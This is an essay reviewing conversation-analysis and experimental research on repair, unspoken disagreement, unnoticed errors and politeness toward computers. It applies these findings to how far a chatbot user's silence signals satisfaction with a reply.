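These few cases are weak evidence of how often people let errors pass, and Sara may have been half listening. They also came to light because the speakers corrected themselves. If Claire hadn't corrected "Friday", the transcript would contain a wrong day followed by "Mm hm", and a reader who didn't know Sara's timetable would have no reason to suspect an error. A developer reading a chat log usually has the same problem, since the log doesn't show, for example, what kind of oven the user has.

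An "mm hm" still means something in ordinary talk. Schegloff, in *Third Turn Repair*, treats it as passing up a chance to raise trouble with what the speaker has just said. Elsewhere he argues that once a remark has passed every point where it could be repaired, participants may treat their understanding of it as confirmed, though he adds that this test isn't foolproof. Sara's "Mm hm" lets Claire carry on with her story, and for that purpose the exact days hardly matter.

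### How often people ask for repair

People may rarely correct each other, but they ask each other for clarification very often. The best figures come from Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), who filmed informal conversations among families and friends for *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. The conversations were in twelve languages from eight language families, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. To avoid relying too heavily on a few talkers, they took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as possible.

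The recordings, 48.5 hours of talk, contained 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair, in which the listener signals trouble and the original speaker deals with it, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Leaving aside repeated attempts at the same trouble, 95% of cases began within 4.13 minutes of the previous one. In every language studied, listeners used the same three basic forms: an open request such as "Huh?", a question about one part such as "Who?", and a guess to confirm such as "She had a boy?" They tended to choose the most specific form they could.

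Asking also took little effort. The request and the answer together were, on average, about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble. Asking in a chat usually takes more effort.

Listeners can often ask for clarification and still rarely correct the speaker. Asking "Who?" leaves the speaker to supply the answer, and Schegloff and colleagues found no restriction on such questions comparable to the one on correction. Dingemanse and colleagues counted the trouble in hearing or understanding that listeners raised, not disagreement, so their count would leave out a listener who understood a false statement and let it stand.

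The researchers also couldn't count trouble that nobody raised. They would have found the same 2,053 cases if listeners had trouble every 1.4 minutes and always raised it, or had trouble about every 42 seconds and raised it half the time. The count therefore doesn't show what share of listeners who have trouble stay silent, which is the figure we need to apply Bayes' rule.

The rate also can't be applied to chat, partly because some of the trouble was in hearing, and written replies don't have to be heard. When listeners asked for repair, the estimated chance that they used an open form such as "Huh?" was 39% under ordinary conditions and 78% with background noise during the remark.

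### Letting it pass

People who share a language and know each other well routinely ask for clarification. In *The discursive accomplishment of normality*, Firth (1996) studied managers talking at work in English, which was nobody's first language. He describes how they worked to make the conversation seem normal despite some very unusual English.

One way speakers of English as a lingua franca handle a communication problem is to let it pass. In *Dealing with Communicative Problems in English as a Lingua Franca*, Nowicka (2008) summarises this idea, which Firth took up from earlier work by Jordan and Fuller. Listeners who judge a problem harmless wait for it to clear up as the talk goes on, and step in only if the conversation is in danger of breaking down. They are much stricter when somebody is spelling a name, because later talk won't clear up a wrong letter.

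Leyland (2011), in *For Mutual Intelligibility, Must English as a Lingua Franca Be Standardized?*, describes an interview for a Eurovision Song Contest website in which the Austrian interviewer asks Latvia's 2009 contestant why he chose a rock song. The singer says, "I don't know. Just like that." The interviewer replies "Just come up", which is no more standard, and they carry on. Leyland counts this as letting it pass, but it is a mild case, because the interviewer seems to have understood the answer well enough and let pass only its odd wording, not a gap in his understanding.

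One of Nowicka's own recordings is more useful on that point. Two Polish students are interviewing a Chinese teacher of English for a class assignment and want to know which nations the Chinese consider lazy. One student works up to the question in stages, and the teacher says "mhm" or something similar in seven turns before asking, "you mean other nations?" Anyone who stopped reading after the seventh "mhm" would probably think he understood the question. He may have been unsure of it for some time, or he may have been waiting for the student to get to the point. Nowicka also suggests that he found the subject delicate. In any case, he could not delay indefinitely, because an interviewee has to answer.

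The difference between the family conversations and the business talk has much the same explanation. Listeners speak up when a problem keeps them from doing what they have to do next. A friend who misses a name may be unable to follow the rest of the story, but a manager may still be able to settle the order after missing one word of a long explanation.

Suppose the recipe tells the user to "truss" the chicken, and the user doesn't know the word. The user can let it pass if the bird is already tied up with string, but the word starts to matter if the next message is a question about how long the trussing takes. A user who never mentions the word may have known it, looked it up elsewhere or done without it.

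### Corrections that don't look like corrections

Some users correct the model so quietly that it could easily miss the correction. The term "embedded correction" comes from *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation* (Jefferson, 1987) and means using the right form in one's next turn without remarking on the other person's mistake. Suppose a zoo visitor asks how old the crocodile is, and the keeper replies, "That alligator is about forty." If the visitor then asks what the alligator eats, the correction has succeeded without either of them having to stop and discuss it.

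In the chat about the chicken, an embedded correction might be "With the fan oven at 180, when should the carrots go in?" The message asks about the next step and doesn't contain "no" or "actually", so a program that searches for words of complaint would miss the correction. Yet the message replaces the model's temperature and mentions the fan. If the model keeps calculating from 200 °C, it has missed the user's correction too.

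Different wording isn't always a correction, though. A British user may write "courgettes" after the model writes "zucchini" because that is the British word. A change from 200 to 180 matters more because it affects the cooking, but it could be a typing error. The model can use the new figure and say that it is doing so, so the user can easily object.

A speaker whose question has been misunderstood can also ask it again. In a phone call that Schegloff analyses, Betty gathers that Ann's husband, Bud, hasn't gone golfing, and asks Ann to confirm this. Ann thinks that Betty is asking about her, and complains that she won't be allowed in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww" and then asks whether Bud wasn't playing golf, as if for the first time, instead of saying "No, I meant Bud". Schegloff notes that someone who lets a misunderstanding pass like this can appear to have endorsed it. A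 user who gets a recipe for chicken thighs, says thanks, and then asks how to roast a whole chicken may be doing what Betty did. If so, a model that treats the second request as a new topic will miss the sign that its first answer didn't help.

### What the user might be holding back

A user who doesn't correct a model may be holding back a request for clarification, a "No, I meant..." or a correction of fact. When people talk to each other, they seem to hold back some of these more than others.

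Requests for clarification are common and carry little risk of offence. If users behaved like the friends and relatives in the recordings, a user who didn't ask for clarification would probably have understood what they needed for their next step. This inference is weaker when the unclear part doesn't affect that step, or when the user is working in a second language and is used to letting things pass.

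"No, I meant..." should be easier still to say. The user knows better than anyone what they were asking for. They are also clarifying their own words, so the preference for self-correction, if it applies here, should make it easier to speak up. When the reply plainly shows how the model interpreted the request and the user carries on with it, that is fairly good evidence that the model answered the right question, though not that it answered it well. But people sometimes handle a misunderstanding in another way, as Betty did. The setting matters too, since Schegloff cites a study by Button that found no third-position repair in job interviews.

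Silence means least when the model gets a fact wrong. Suppose the model remarks in passing that fan ovens cook more slowly than ordinary ones, and the user knows this is false. The user has still understood the remark and can ask about the vegetables without disputing it. Schegloff and colleagues found that people in this situation give the next response instead of a correction. Unless the user needs the claim for what comes next, their silence is barely evidence that they believe it, and even weaker evidence that it is true.

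## Recorded conversations: how people disagree without saying so

People who disagree often reply without saying that they disagree. Conversation analysts study this under the heading of preference organisation. A preferred response goes along with the previous speaker, for example by accepting an invitation or sharing an opinion. A dispreferred response refuses or disagrees, and speakers typically delay, soften or explain it. As with the preference for self-correction, "preference" here doesn't mean what people privately want. Sacks (1987) first described the pattern in *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation*, and Pomerantz (1984) collected cases in which people were silent before they disagreed.

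The standard example comes from a phone call between two women, Rose and Bea. When Rose says that Bea should come and see her sometimes, Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has finished. But when Rose invites her for coffee that same morning, Bea refuses without saying "no". She first thanks Rose ("Well that's awfully sweet of you"), then hedges by saying she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she has placed an advertisement in the paper and must stay near the phone.

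Speakers can also agree in part. In another call, Ed suggests Thursday evening to Leslie. She says yes, then remembers that she is going out at about half past seven, and adds that she will be home before then.

Some refusals look even less like refusals. Emma tells Nancy she would love her to come down for a visit, and Nancy answers, "You're a real sweetheart." Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, count this as a refusal because Nancy compliments Emma when she could have accepted. They also count Joanne's reply when Mark asks her to call him on Saturday morning and she says she'll probably call him on Thursday.

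Sometimes the first speaker removes the need to disagree by changing the question. In a recording from Pomerantz's work, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds, and then asks, "Nothing special?" The listener can now agree by saying "No." A transcript that left out the silence would contain no sign that the two had been about to disagree.

### How much a delay reveals

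If refusals come late, a listener could in principle detect one from the delay before hearing it. Kendrick and Torreira tested this by measuring the delays, in milliseconds, before 195 responses to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals in recorded phone calls. They classified 123 responses as acceptances and 72 as refusals.

The most common delay before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals. When the researchers measured to the first sound of any kind, refusals came slightly sooner, because people often breathe in before refusing and can do so while the other person is still talking. Refusals were clearly slower only when the researchers measured to the first word after any "well" or "um". The most common delay was then about 600 milliseconds for refusals and 300 for acceptances.

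About a quarter of the refusals, however, began more than 700 milliseconds after the other person had finished, compared with 9% of the acceptances. A few very late responses can raise an average a lot, which may be why an earlier study by Stivers and colleagues (2009) found mean delays of about 75 milliseconds for "yes" answers and 400 for "no".

Kendrick and Torreira then separated whether people accepted or refused from how they phrased it. Some acceptances were hedged or grudging, and some refusals were blunt. For example, when Mark asked Nan whether she wanted to go to a carnival, she said "Oh no" after a tenth of a second. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages they report.

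| Response | Number | Most common delay before the first word | Began after about 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2 |
| Hedged acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 9 |
| Softened refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 17 |
| Blunt refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the other speaker finished | 1 |

Of the 29 late responses, 18 were refusals, but 26 were hedged or softened. A long delay is therefore a better sign of reservations than of refusal.

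The same counts can be used with Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of a refusal from the delay. Refusals made up 37% of all responses and 62% of the late ones, so a long delay is moderately good evidence of refusal. A prompt reply lowers the estimate only to 33%, since three quarters of the people who refused did so without a long delay.

These figures may understate how often a very long silence signals a refusal. Kendrick and Torreira left out cases in which the first speaker added something after a silence, as in the question about the cook, because the addition made the delay hard to measure. Speakers presumably add such things most often when a silence has begun to sound like a refusal. Listeners seem to be sensitive to delays of this length. In an experiment by Roberts and Francis (2013), people heard someone agree to a request after gaps of different lengths and rated how willing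 the speaker was. The ratings stayed about the same for gaps of up to 700 milliseconds and dropped between 700 and 800.

Wording was at least as informative as timing. Refusals made up 78% of the responses that opened with "well", 67% of those that opened with "um" or "uhm", and only 21% of those with no "well", "um" or opening breath. Acceptances made up 83% of the plainly worded or blunt responses but still 40% of the hedged and softened ones, so someone who hedges has often said yes. A written record would preserve only some of this, because Kendrick and Torreira also counted an acceptance as hedged if the speaker's voice was low or flat, or if the other person went on to treat the answer as inadequate.

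### When a missing answer counts as resistance

In a doctor's surgery, people sometimes treat a missing "yes" as a problem in itself. Stivers (2005), in *Parent Resistance to Physicians' Treatment Recommendations*, studied 360 recorded visits to paediatricians, focusing on children with colds, ear infections and similar illnesses. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, so antibiotics usually don't help. But in surveys Stivers cites, 48% to 65% of parents came expecting antibiotics.

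Parents responded differently to diagnoses than to treatment recommendations. One father said nothing while a doctor described his son's infected ear as bulging and red, although he could have spoken at several points. When she said the boy needed antibiotics, he immediately said "Alright." A mother answered "Mm" to a diagnosis and "Okay" to the medicine that followed. Doctors pressed parents to respond to a recommendation and didn't start to close the visit without a response, but they didn't press for one after a diagnosis, which both sides treated as the doctor's business. Stivers concludes that doctors and parents treat a recommendation as a proposal that the parent has to accept before the visit can move on.

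One doctor tells a mother that her son needs perhaps another week to get rid of his cough, and the mother gives a barely audible "Mm hm". The doctor recommends fluids and gets no reply. She explains why the boy had been dizzy, recommends fluids again, and says that she may need to see him if the fever returns. The mother then says she has been worried because another son had the same illness and ended up on antibiotics, and she wants to know how to prevent that from happening again.

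A father stays silent for longer while his daughter's doctor recommends watching the girl's viral infection, gives reasons and repeats the recommendation. He first asks whether the girl can go to preschool, and a few lines later he asks, "Are you gonna give her antibiotics?" Anyone who heard only the first question would probably suppose that he had accepted the plan and moved on to practical matters, as one might suppose when a user asks which vegetables go with the chicken.

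Heritage and Sefi (1992), in *Dilemmas of advice*, found a similar pattern when health visitors, the British community nurses who visit new parents, advised first-time mothers. Some mothers resisted the advice by answering only "mm hm" or "yeah", which Heritage and Sefi call unmarked acknowledgements. A mother who answers this way acknowledges that the nurse spoke, but doesn't treat what she heard as advice or commit to following it. In some visits, the mother later resisted more openly.

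"Mm hm" doesn't always mean resistance, since people say it all the time during other people's stories. *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986) explains that a listener who says it there is treating the story as unfinished and passing up the chance to take a longer turn. A listener who says "Oh wow" goes further and responds to what was remarkable in the story. "Mm hm" is enough for a storyteller, who usually needs only permission to continue, but not for a doctor who has just proposed a treatment and needs a decision.

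"Okay" is harder to interpret. Stivers treats it as acceptance when the speaker's voice falls at the end. When the intonation is level or rises slightly, it may only acknowledge what the doctor said, though she notes that this needs more investigation. A bare "okay" is therefore often real acceptance, and people in the room can tell from the intonation whether it is.

Stivers picked especially clear examples and doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so her study can't establish what share of quiet parents were unhappy. Some of the recordings are audio only, so a parent who seemed silent may have nodded, although the doctors carried on as if they hadn't received an answer. The study is better evidence of how doctors respond when parents don't express acceptance than of what the parents were thinking.

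Doctors can also see more resistance than parents intend. One father, whose two sons were ill, told the doctor that antibiotics had cured his own sore throat. The doctor replied that he would prescribe them if the father absolutely insisted, even though he didn't think they were the right medicine. The father protested that he had only been describing what had happened to him. Someone who reads too much into a hesitant response may give up a recommendation they believe is correct, as this doctor offered to do.

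Unlike these parents, chat users can read a recipe and ask something else without first agreeing to cook it, and the model doesn't need their agreement to answer the next question. A missing "okay" after a recipe is therefore unremarkable, much like a missing response to a diagnosis. The comparison with the parents is closer when the model asks for a decision. Suppose it asks whether to add the ingredients to the user's supermarket order, and the user replies by asking which wine to serve. The user has passed over a yes-or-no question, so the model has less reason to assume a yes. Stivers's recordings don't test this extension of her argument to chat.

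### What survives in typed chat

A chat model usually receives only the finished message, with no record of the user's hesitation. Even timing data would be hard to interpret, because a two-minute gap could mean reluctance, careful reading or a break. The 700-millisecond threshold doesn't help, because typing even a short sentence takes several seconds. Text also leaves out gaze and the intonation that distinguishes a willing "okay" from a reluctant one.

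Typing also lets people take back an objection before anyone sees it. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, studied private Facebook chats between two people and found that writers repair what they type, as speakers repair what they say. Both people can see some of these repairs, but only the writer knows about those made while composing a message. In the chat about the chicken, the user could type "Isn't 200 a bit hot", delete it and ask about vegetables instead. If the user had said the same words to someone in a kitchen before breaking off, the listener would already have heard the objection.

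Meredith and Stokoe argue that researchers should treat online chat as an adaptation of spoken conversation. If they are right, people who soften disagreement in speech may well do so in writing. But their study is about repair, as is *Repair in chats* (Schönfeldt and Golato, 2003), an earlier study of a German web chat, so neither establishes how people disagree in text. Both also studied people writing to other people. Users who feel less need to be tactful with software may simply say no, which would make softened replies to a model rarer than in these phone calls.

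The table lists cues of disagreement that would still be visible in a typed message. All the evidence for them comes from speech, so even the best-supported cues are untested when the listener is a language model.

| Cue | Example in the chat | Support from recorded talk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with "well" | "Well, I could try that" | Good. In Kendrick and Torreira's calls, most responses that began this way were refusals |
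| Hedged agreement | "I suppose that could work" | Good as a sign of reservations, weaker as a sign of refusal |
| Narrower restatement | "So eighty minutes, if I use a small bird" | Some, when the speaker adds a condition, as Leslie did about Thursday. Merely repeating one part of a reply is conjecture |
| Request for alternatives | "Is there another way to do it?" | Some. Stivers counts a parent's proposal of a different treatment as open resistance, but this question doesn't propose anything |
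| Shorter replies | "ok", after several long messages | Mixed. A bare acknowledgement can withhold acceptance of advice, but plain acceptances are often short as well |
| Abrupt change of topic | "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" | Conjecture |

Length is a particularly unreliable sign of satisfaction. Bea accepted an invitation in a few words but took several clauses to turn one down. If users behave like her, they may reply briefly when they are content and put a refusal inside a long, appreciative message. A program that scores messages for friendly words would probably rate "that's awfully sweet of you" as praise.

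The cues are also hard to interpret in combination. Suppose the user reads the recipe and writes, "Okay, that could work. Is there another way to do it?" A program that looks for explicit objections would find none and might well count the message as a missing correction.

The message doesn't rule out that the user is happy with the recipe and wants to compare it with another before choosing. "Okay" would then be a real acceptance of the recipe as one possibility, and "could" would mean only that the choice is still open.

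Alternatively, the user may be turning the recipe down politely. "That could work" would then serve the same purpose as Bea's thanks, and the user would be asking the model for something better. A polite refusal is more likely when the user both hedges and asks for an alternative than when they do only one. But the two signs together add less evidence than they would if they were independent, because a user who is only comparing recipes also has a reason to write both.

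The user may also like most of the recipe and object to one part, such as the temperature, but "another way to do it" doesn't identify that part. A model might treat the message as a rejection of roasting and respond with a recipe for chicken stew, or it might offer a different roast that keeps the 200 °C the user wanted to change.

The hedge may be unrelated to the quality of the reply. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, Skip asks whether Sunday would be all right, and Joyce answers, "Yes, as far as I know." She then checks the date with her husband. The user may likewise be waiting to find out whether a guest eats chicken or whether the oven will be free.

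The wording suggests that the user has some reservation, but not what it is. Their later messages may show that. If the user asks "What about at 180?", the problem was probably the temperature. If they look at the alternative and then ask when to put the carrots in with the original roast, they were more likely comparing the two. If they never mention chicken again, all of these readings remain possible.

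## Experiments on noticing problems and speaking up

A user who doesn't correct a wrong reply has either missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. The log usually looks the same in both cases. Experimenters can tell the two cases apart by planting an error and then asking people whether they saw it.

Noticing and speaking up both limit how many errors users correct:

share of errors corrected = share noticed × share of noticed errors that people mention

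### Crossed conversations

Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, asked 20 students and professors what would happen if someone mid-conversation suddenly began talking as if to somebody else. All 20 expected the other person to notice. The researchers then created this situation in an experiment.

Pairs of students who had just met sat in separate rooms and chatted by instant message for 15 minutes. Both members of a pair had the same cartoon of five famous people, but coloured differently. Twenty students had to find the colour differences, and another twenty discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. Four times during each chat, the software secretly connected each student for 30 seconds to a member of another pair, whose cartoon showed five other people. Messages from this other student still appeared under the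 label "Partner".

Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) print part of one of these chats in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech*. A student received the stray remark "she looks like a singer" and asked, "who looks like a singer?" By then the software had restored the original pairs, so the question went to the student's real partner, who had said nothing about a singer. The partner answered that it was Cleopatra, who seemed to have a makeshift microphone in her hand. The student had asked for clarification, as a careful listener would, and still got a plausible answer from the wrong person.

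After the chat, the researchers told the students that half of all participants had received some messages meant for someone else, and offered each student $3 for correctly guessing which half they were in. In fact, all forty had received such messages. Depending on the analysis, between 27% and 42% failed to notice. The 42% comes from the colour task. The 27% comes from the discussion task, after Galantucci and Roberts excluded students whose answers contradicted each other and students whose chats contained no blatant sign of a crossing. Only 11 students remained, so the 95% confidence interval for the 27% is wide, from about 6% to 61%.

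Some of the correct guesses in the main experiment were probably luck. The researchers put twenty more students through the same procedure without crossing any chats, and six of them (four of ten in the colour task, two of ten in the discussion) wrongly guessed that theirs had been crossed. Of the forty students in the crossed chats, 26 (65%) guessed correctly. If those who noticed nothing guessed "crossed" 30% of the time, as the control students did, then about half of the forty noticed. This estimate is rough because it depends on only twenty control students, but it suggests that the published range may be too low.

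Galantucci and Roberts emphasise that the students did no better than a coin toss. But with 15 or 19 people in a group, only a very high success rate would have been clearly better than that. The control students are a more useful comparison. They guessed "crossed" less than half as often as the students whose chats really were crossed, which means many students did notice.

The signs were also easy to find for anyone who was looking. Four judges who knew about the experiment read a mixture of crossed and ordinary transcripts, and misclassified one of the twenty crossed transcripts from the colour task and four of the twenty from the discussion. A developer searching a log for errors is in much the same position, and may find it hard to believe that a silent user overlooked something so obvious.

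### Planted remarks

Crossing two chats produces some messages that fit the wrong conversation by chance. To avoid this, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, replaced one message from each student with a line the researchers had written. Eighty students discussed a picture of six famous people. For half of them, the planted line named somebody who wasn't in the picture, as in "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". For the other half, the line named someone in the picture but didn't match the sender's gender, so a man might seem to call Marilyn Monroe an icon for women like him. The two students had sat facing each other before the chat began, so each had seen the other.

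The researchers then told each student that they had planted a line, showed the student the transcript and asked which line it was. Of the 26 students who did this task after guessing that their chat was normal, 14 picked a line more than three lines away from the planted one. Rereading didn't reliably help, even when they knew there was something to find. Another student had correctly guessed that his chat contained a planted line, but only because of a remark about watching *Inglourious Basterds*, which his partner had actually written.

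In a third experiment, Roberts and colleagues used spoken conversations instead of typed ones. Thirty students each talked face to face with someone secretly working for the researchers, about questions such as whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave. While the student was silent, the researchers' assistant said clearly, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists use as an example of grammatical nonsense. A minute later an experimenter interrupted and took the student away to answer questions. Twenty of the thirty thought they hadn't heard a nonsensical sentence, and their average confidence in this was 8.8 out of 10. Of the ten who thought they had, only one could pick the sentence out of a list.

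| Experiment | What was wrong | Share who missed it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galantucci and Roberts, colour task | Stray messages | 8 of 19 (42%) | 20–67% |
| Galantucci and Roberts, discussion | Stray messages | 5 of 15 (33%) | 12–62% |
| Roberts and colleagues, chat | A person not in the picture | 15 of 35 (43%) | 26–61% |
| Roberts and colleagues, chat | Sender of the wrong gender | 11 of 33 (33%) | 18–52% |
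| Roberts and colleagues, face to face | A nonsensical sentence | 20 of 30 (67%) | 47–83% |

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the students cared more about having a pleasant conversation than about getting every detail right. This could explain why they did worst face to face, where the pressure to be agreeable is greatest. Some may also have noticed the odd line briefly, taken it for a joke or a typing mistake, and forgotten it before the questions came.

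The studies tested whether people notice a problem, so they don't measure the share of dissatisfied users who stay silent. They are better evidence that a user can pass over a bad reply without being dissatisfied. Chatbot users may do this more or less often than the participants did. Someone who wants to cook a chicken has more reason to read carefully than a student earning $20 to chat about celebrities. But the planted lines clashed with the conversation, while a language model's mistakes usually fit it very well, which makes them harder to notice. Roberts and colleagues mention the "Moses illusion", in which people overlook a wrong detail because it is close to the right one. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the ark. A recipe that says 200 °C when it should say 180 contains the same kind of error.

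### When accuracy is the point

Micklos, Walker and Fay (2020), in *Are People Sensitive to Problems in Communication?*, had 44 pairs of participants communicate by text chat. One partner described an abstract geometric shape and the other tried to identify it from the description. The pairs did this 72 times, swapping roles, and the same shapes appeared repeatedly.

The listener, who had to identify the shape, was less confident in rounds that went wrong. Pairs also succeeded less often when the listener asked for clarification. Micklos and colleagues conclude that people are somewhat sensitive to communication problems, that they ask for clarification at appropriate moments, and that a request for clarification is a sign of trouble.

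A round without a request was therefore more likely to be a success, so silence in this task was evidence of understanding. The crossed chats gave less reason to rely on silence, and the task probably explains part of the difference. Here the listener had to choose a shape, and each choice was either right or wrong. In the crossed chats, people discussing a day out with Cleopatra could carry on without making sense of a remark about Oprah. The managers who let unclear words pass in business calls behaved similarly, dealing with a problem only when it got in their way. The user with the fan oven has to make a choice when setting the dial, but not when asking about vegetables.

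The task can't explain everything, because the students looking for colour differences also needed accurate information from their partners, and eight of nineteen still missed the crossings. Galantucci and Roberts also asked each student only once, at the end, whether something had gone wrong, while Micklos and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful rounds. Listeners could be less confident on average in the failed rounds and still feel quite sure in many of them.

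People can also be confident and badly wrong about how much was understood. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* reports an experiment in which native Mandarin speakers spoke Chinese to Americans who didn't know the language. The Americans greatly overestimated how well they had understood the speakers' intentions. The speakers also overestimated how much the Americans had understood, even when they knew that their listeners spoke no Chinese. If people can feel they understand a language they don't speak, a user can easily feel they understand a recipe they have misread.

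People do respond to some errors in AI answers. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants gave false answers lower accuracy ratings. But average ratings don't show what share of the false answers each person caught. The participants were also rating accuracy because the researchers had asked them to, which makes them more like the judges who read the crossed transcripts than like users planning a meal. To estimate how often users catch a chatbot's errors, researchers would need to plant errors in replies that people wanted for their own purposes, then find out what they had noticed. They could then compare this with what the users had typed.

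### Seeing a problem and saying nothing

A field study on a university campus comes closer to measuring silence among people who have noticed something. In *Just Letting You Know*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) sent out researchers with a red marker line across the nose, a chocolate smudge, or lipstick smeared across the face. Each researcher talked to passers-by long enough that they had to look at her, then paid them $5 to fill in a survey that asked whether they had noticed anything on her face.

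Of 212 people asked whether they had noticed the mark, 155 said they had, and four of those had told the researcher about it. The other 57 said they hadn't, though the researchers suspect that some of them had seen it and denied it to avoid further questions. Taking everyone at their word, 73% noticed the mark and 2.6% of those spoke up, so the researcher heard about it from about 2% of the people she met.

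If dissatisfied users were equally reluctant, their silence would be useless as evidence, because about 97% of them would say nothing, about the same share as among satisfied users. However, people in this study had unusually little reason to speak up. The smudge was on a stranger's face and leaving it there did not affect them, whereas a user who leaves an error in a recipe has to eat the resulting dish. The study is best read as evidence that nearly everyone can stay silent about an obvious flaw, even when pointing it out takes one sentence.

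The survey also asked people why they had kept quiet. About 40% of the comments were about the researcher, such as not wanting to embarrass her. Another 37% were about the respondents themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude or thinking it was none of their business. Fear of embarrassing the other party should matter much less with a chatbot. But some people wrote that they were in a hurry or didn't care, and chatbot users can be in a hurry too.

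Only 3% of the comments mentioned that speaking up might help the researcher. Abi-Esber and colleagues followed this up with five experiments on a total of 1,984 people, and found that people consistently underestimate how much others want to hear about a problem. Their estimates improved when they imagined being the other person. Users may make a related mistake with a chatbot if they don't realise that a correction will change the next answer.

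Seeing a doctor is closer to asking a chatbot for advice, since patients who keep quiet put their own health at risk. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed two groups of American adults online, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. The researchers asked participants whether they had ever avoided telling a health care provider any of seven things, including that they took someone else's medicine or didn't exercise.

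In both groups, patients most often reported that they had disagreed with a recommendation without saying so (45.7% of the younger group and 31.4% of the older group). The next most common answer was that they had not told the provider they didn't understand the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). Patients were thus more likely to have hidden disagreement or confusion about what the doctor said than a bad diet.

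The survey asked whether people had *ever* done this, so it is good evidence that silent disagreement is widespread, but it doesn't show how likely a patient is to stay silent on any one occasion. A developer would need that likelihood to compare patients with users. If everyone disagreed with a doctor twenty times in their life and kept quiet 3% of the time, about 46% of them would have kept quiet at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰), almost exactly the figure for the younger group. But the same figure would result if fewer than half of the group had ever disagreed with a doctor and all of those people had said nothing.

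The results also give some reason to doubt that people speak up when they have a lot to lose. Patients in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld at least one of the seven things, although they need good advice most. But they may have had more chances to withhold something, since people in poor health see doctors more often.

Across all seven topics, patients often said they had withheld something because they didn't want the provider to think they were difficult (51% of instances in the younger group and 38% in the older). Many didn't want to take up more of the provider's time (45% and 36%) or didn't think the matter was important (39% and 33%). A chatbot has no other patients waiting, so the worry about time should disappear, but a user can still decide that a small disagreement isn't worth mentioning.

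### Are people polite to computers?

If people hold back mostly out of courtesy, they should be franker with a machine, unless they are courteous to machines too, as Reeves and Nass (1996) argued. They gave the example of an author who phones a reader to ask how they liked the author's book. The reader will probably say it was fine, but may be less positive if someone else calls to ask.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, reported two experiments based on this idea. In the first, thirty people did a task with a computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed, either on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher than the other two groups did. They behaved like the reader on the phone, even though the computer had no feelings to hurt.

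Later researchers found limits to this. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared how people behaved towards a supposedly human interviewer and a computer interviewer. People did more to engage, appease or defer to the "human" one. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used a structured text conversation to also challenge the claim that people treat humans and computers alike, and described how people's behaviour differed.

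These findings don't contradict those of Nass and colleagues, since people could easily be polite to computers and more polite to other people. Nass and colleagues had participants rate a computer using that same computer, another one or paper. The comparison shows that people can be polite to a computer, but not that they are as polite to it as to a person.

The participants in the politeness experiments all gave opinions because somebody had asked for them, but a user who carries on without correcting a chatbot usually hasn't been asked anything. The experiments are therefore more relevant to what happens when the chatbot itself asks, "Was that helpful?" If users today behave like those thirty people, some of the dissatisfied ones will say yes, and the same question from a separate survey might get a more honest answer. But the computers of the 1990s couldn't hold a conversation like today's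 chatbots, and users might be more polite to a more humanlike program, although people who use a chatbot every day may have stopped being polite to it.

### Asking a machine what it means

In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) studied whether people ask for clarification unprompted. In London, 108 adults each talked for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot that bases its replies on its past conversations with people on the internet. They all spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into the program.

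Half of the participants read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. The other half sat opposite a woman who repeated the replies, which she heard through a hidden earpiece. In each half, the researchers told some people beforehand that the words came from a chatbot and told the others nothing. Someone could therefore spend ten minutes talking to a woman who seemed to be a psychology student called Kim, while everything she said came from Cleverbot or from a few stock answers the researchers had prepared.

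The researchers then marked every turn in the transcripts in which a participant started a repair, for example by asking "What?" or saying that they didn't follow. They left out repairs caused by mishearing, since people reading a screen couldn't mishear. Corti reports in *Developing the cyranoid method* that knowing the words came from a chatbot lowered the odds of a repair after any given reply by 41%, and reading the words on a screen lowered them by 32%. Both estimates are imprecise. For the screen, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 52% reduction.

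To illustrate the reduction in odds with an invented starting point, suppose that people ask for clarification after 20% of replies when they believe they are talking to a person face to face. Telling them that it's a chatbot would reduce this to about 13%. Using a screen as well would reduce it to about 9%, if the effects combine as Corti's model assumes. Silence would then follow 91% of replies instead of 80%. These are shares of all replies, including those that caused no trouble. The experiment suggests that people are more likely to let trouble pass with a machine than with a person, but it doesn't give the share of dissatisfied people who stay silent with either.

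People may have asked fewer questions because they thought a machine deserved less effort, which is how Corti and Gillespie interpret the result. But they may also have been less puzzled, because knowing that a strange remark came from a chatbot explains it in a way that believing it came from a student called Kim does not. They may also have expected questions to be pointless, and with Cleverbot they would often have been right. In another of Corti's experiments, people who chatted with Cleverbot by text rated it about 2 out of 10 for seeming human, compared with nearly 9 for a real person.

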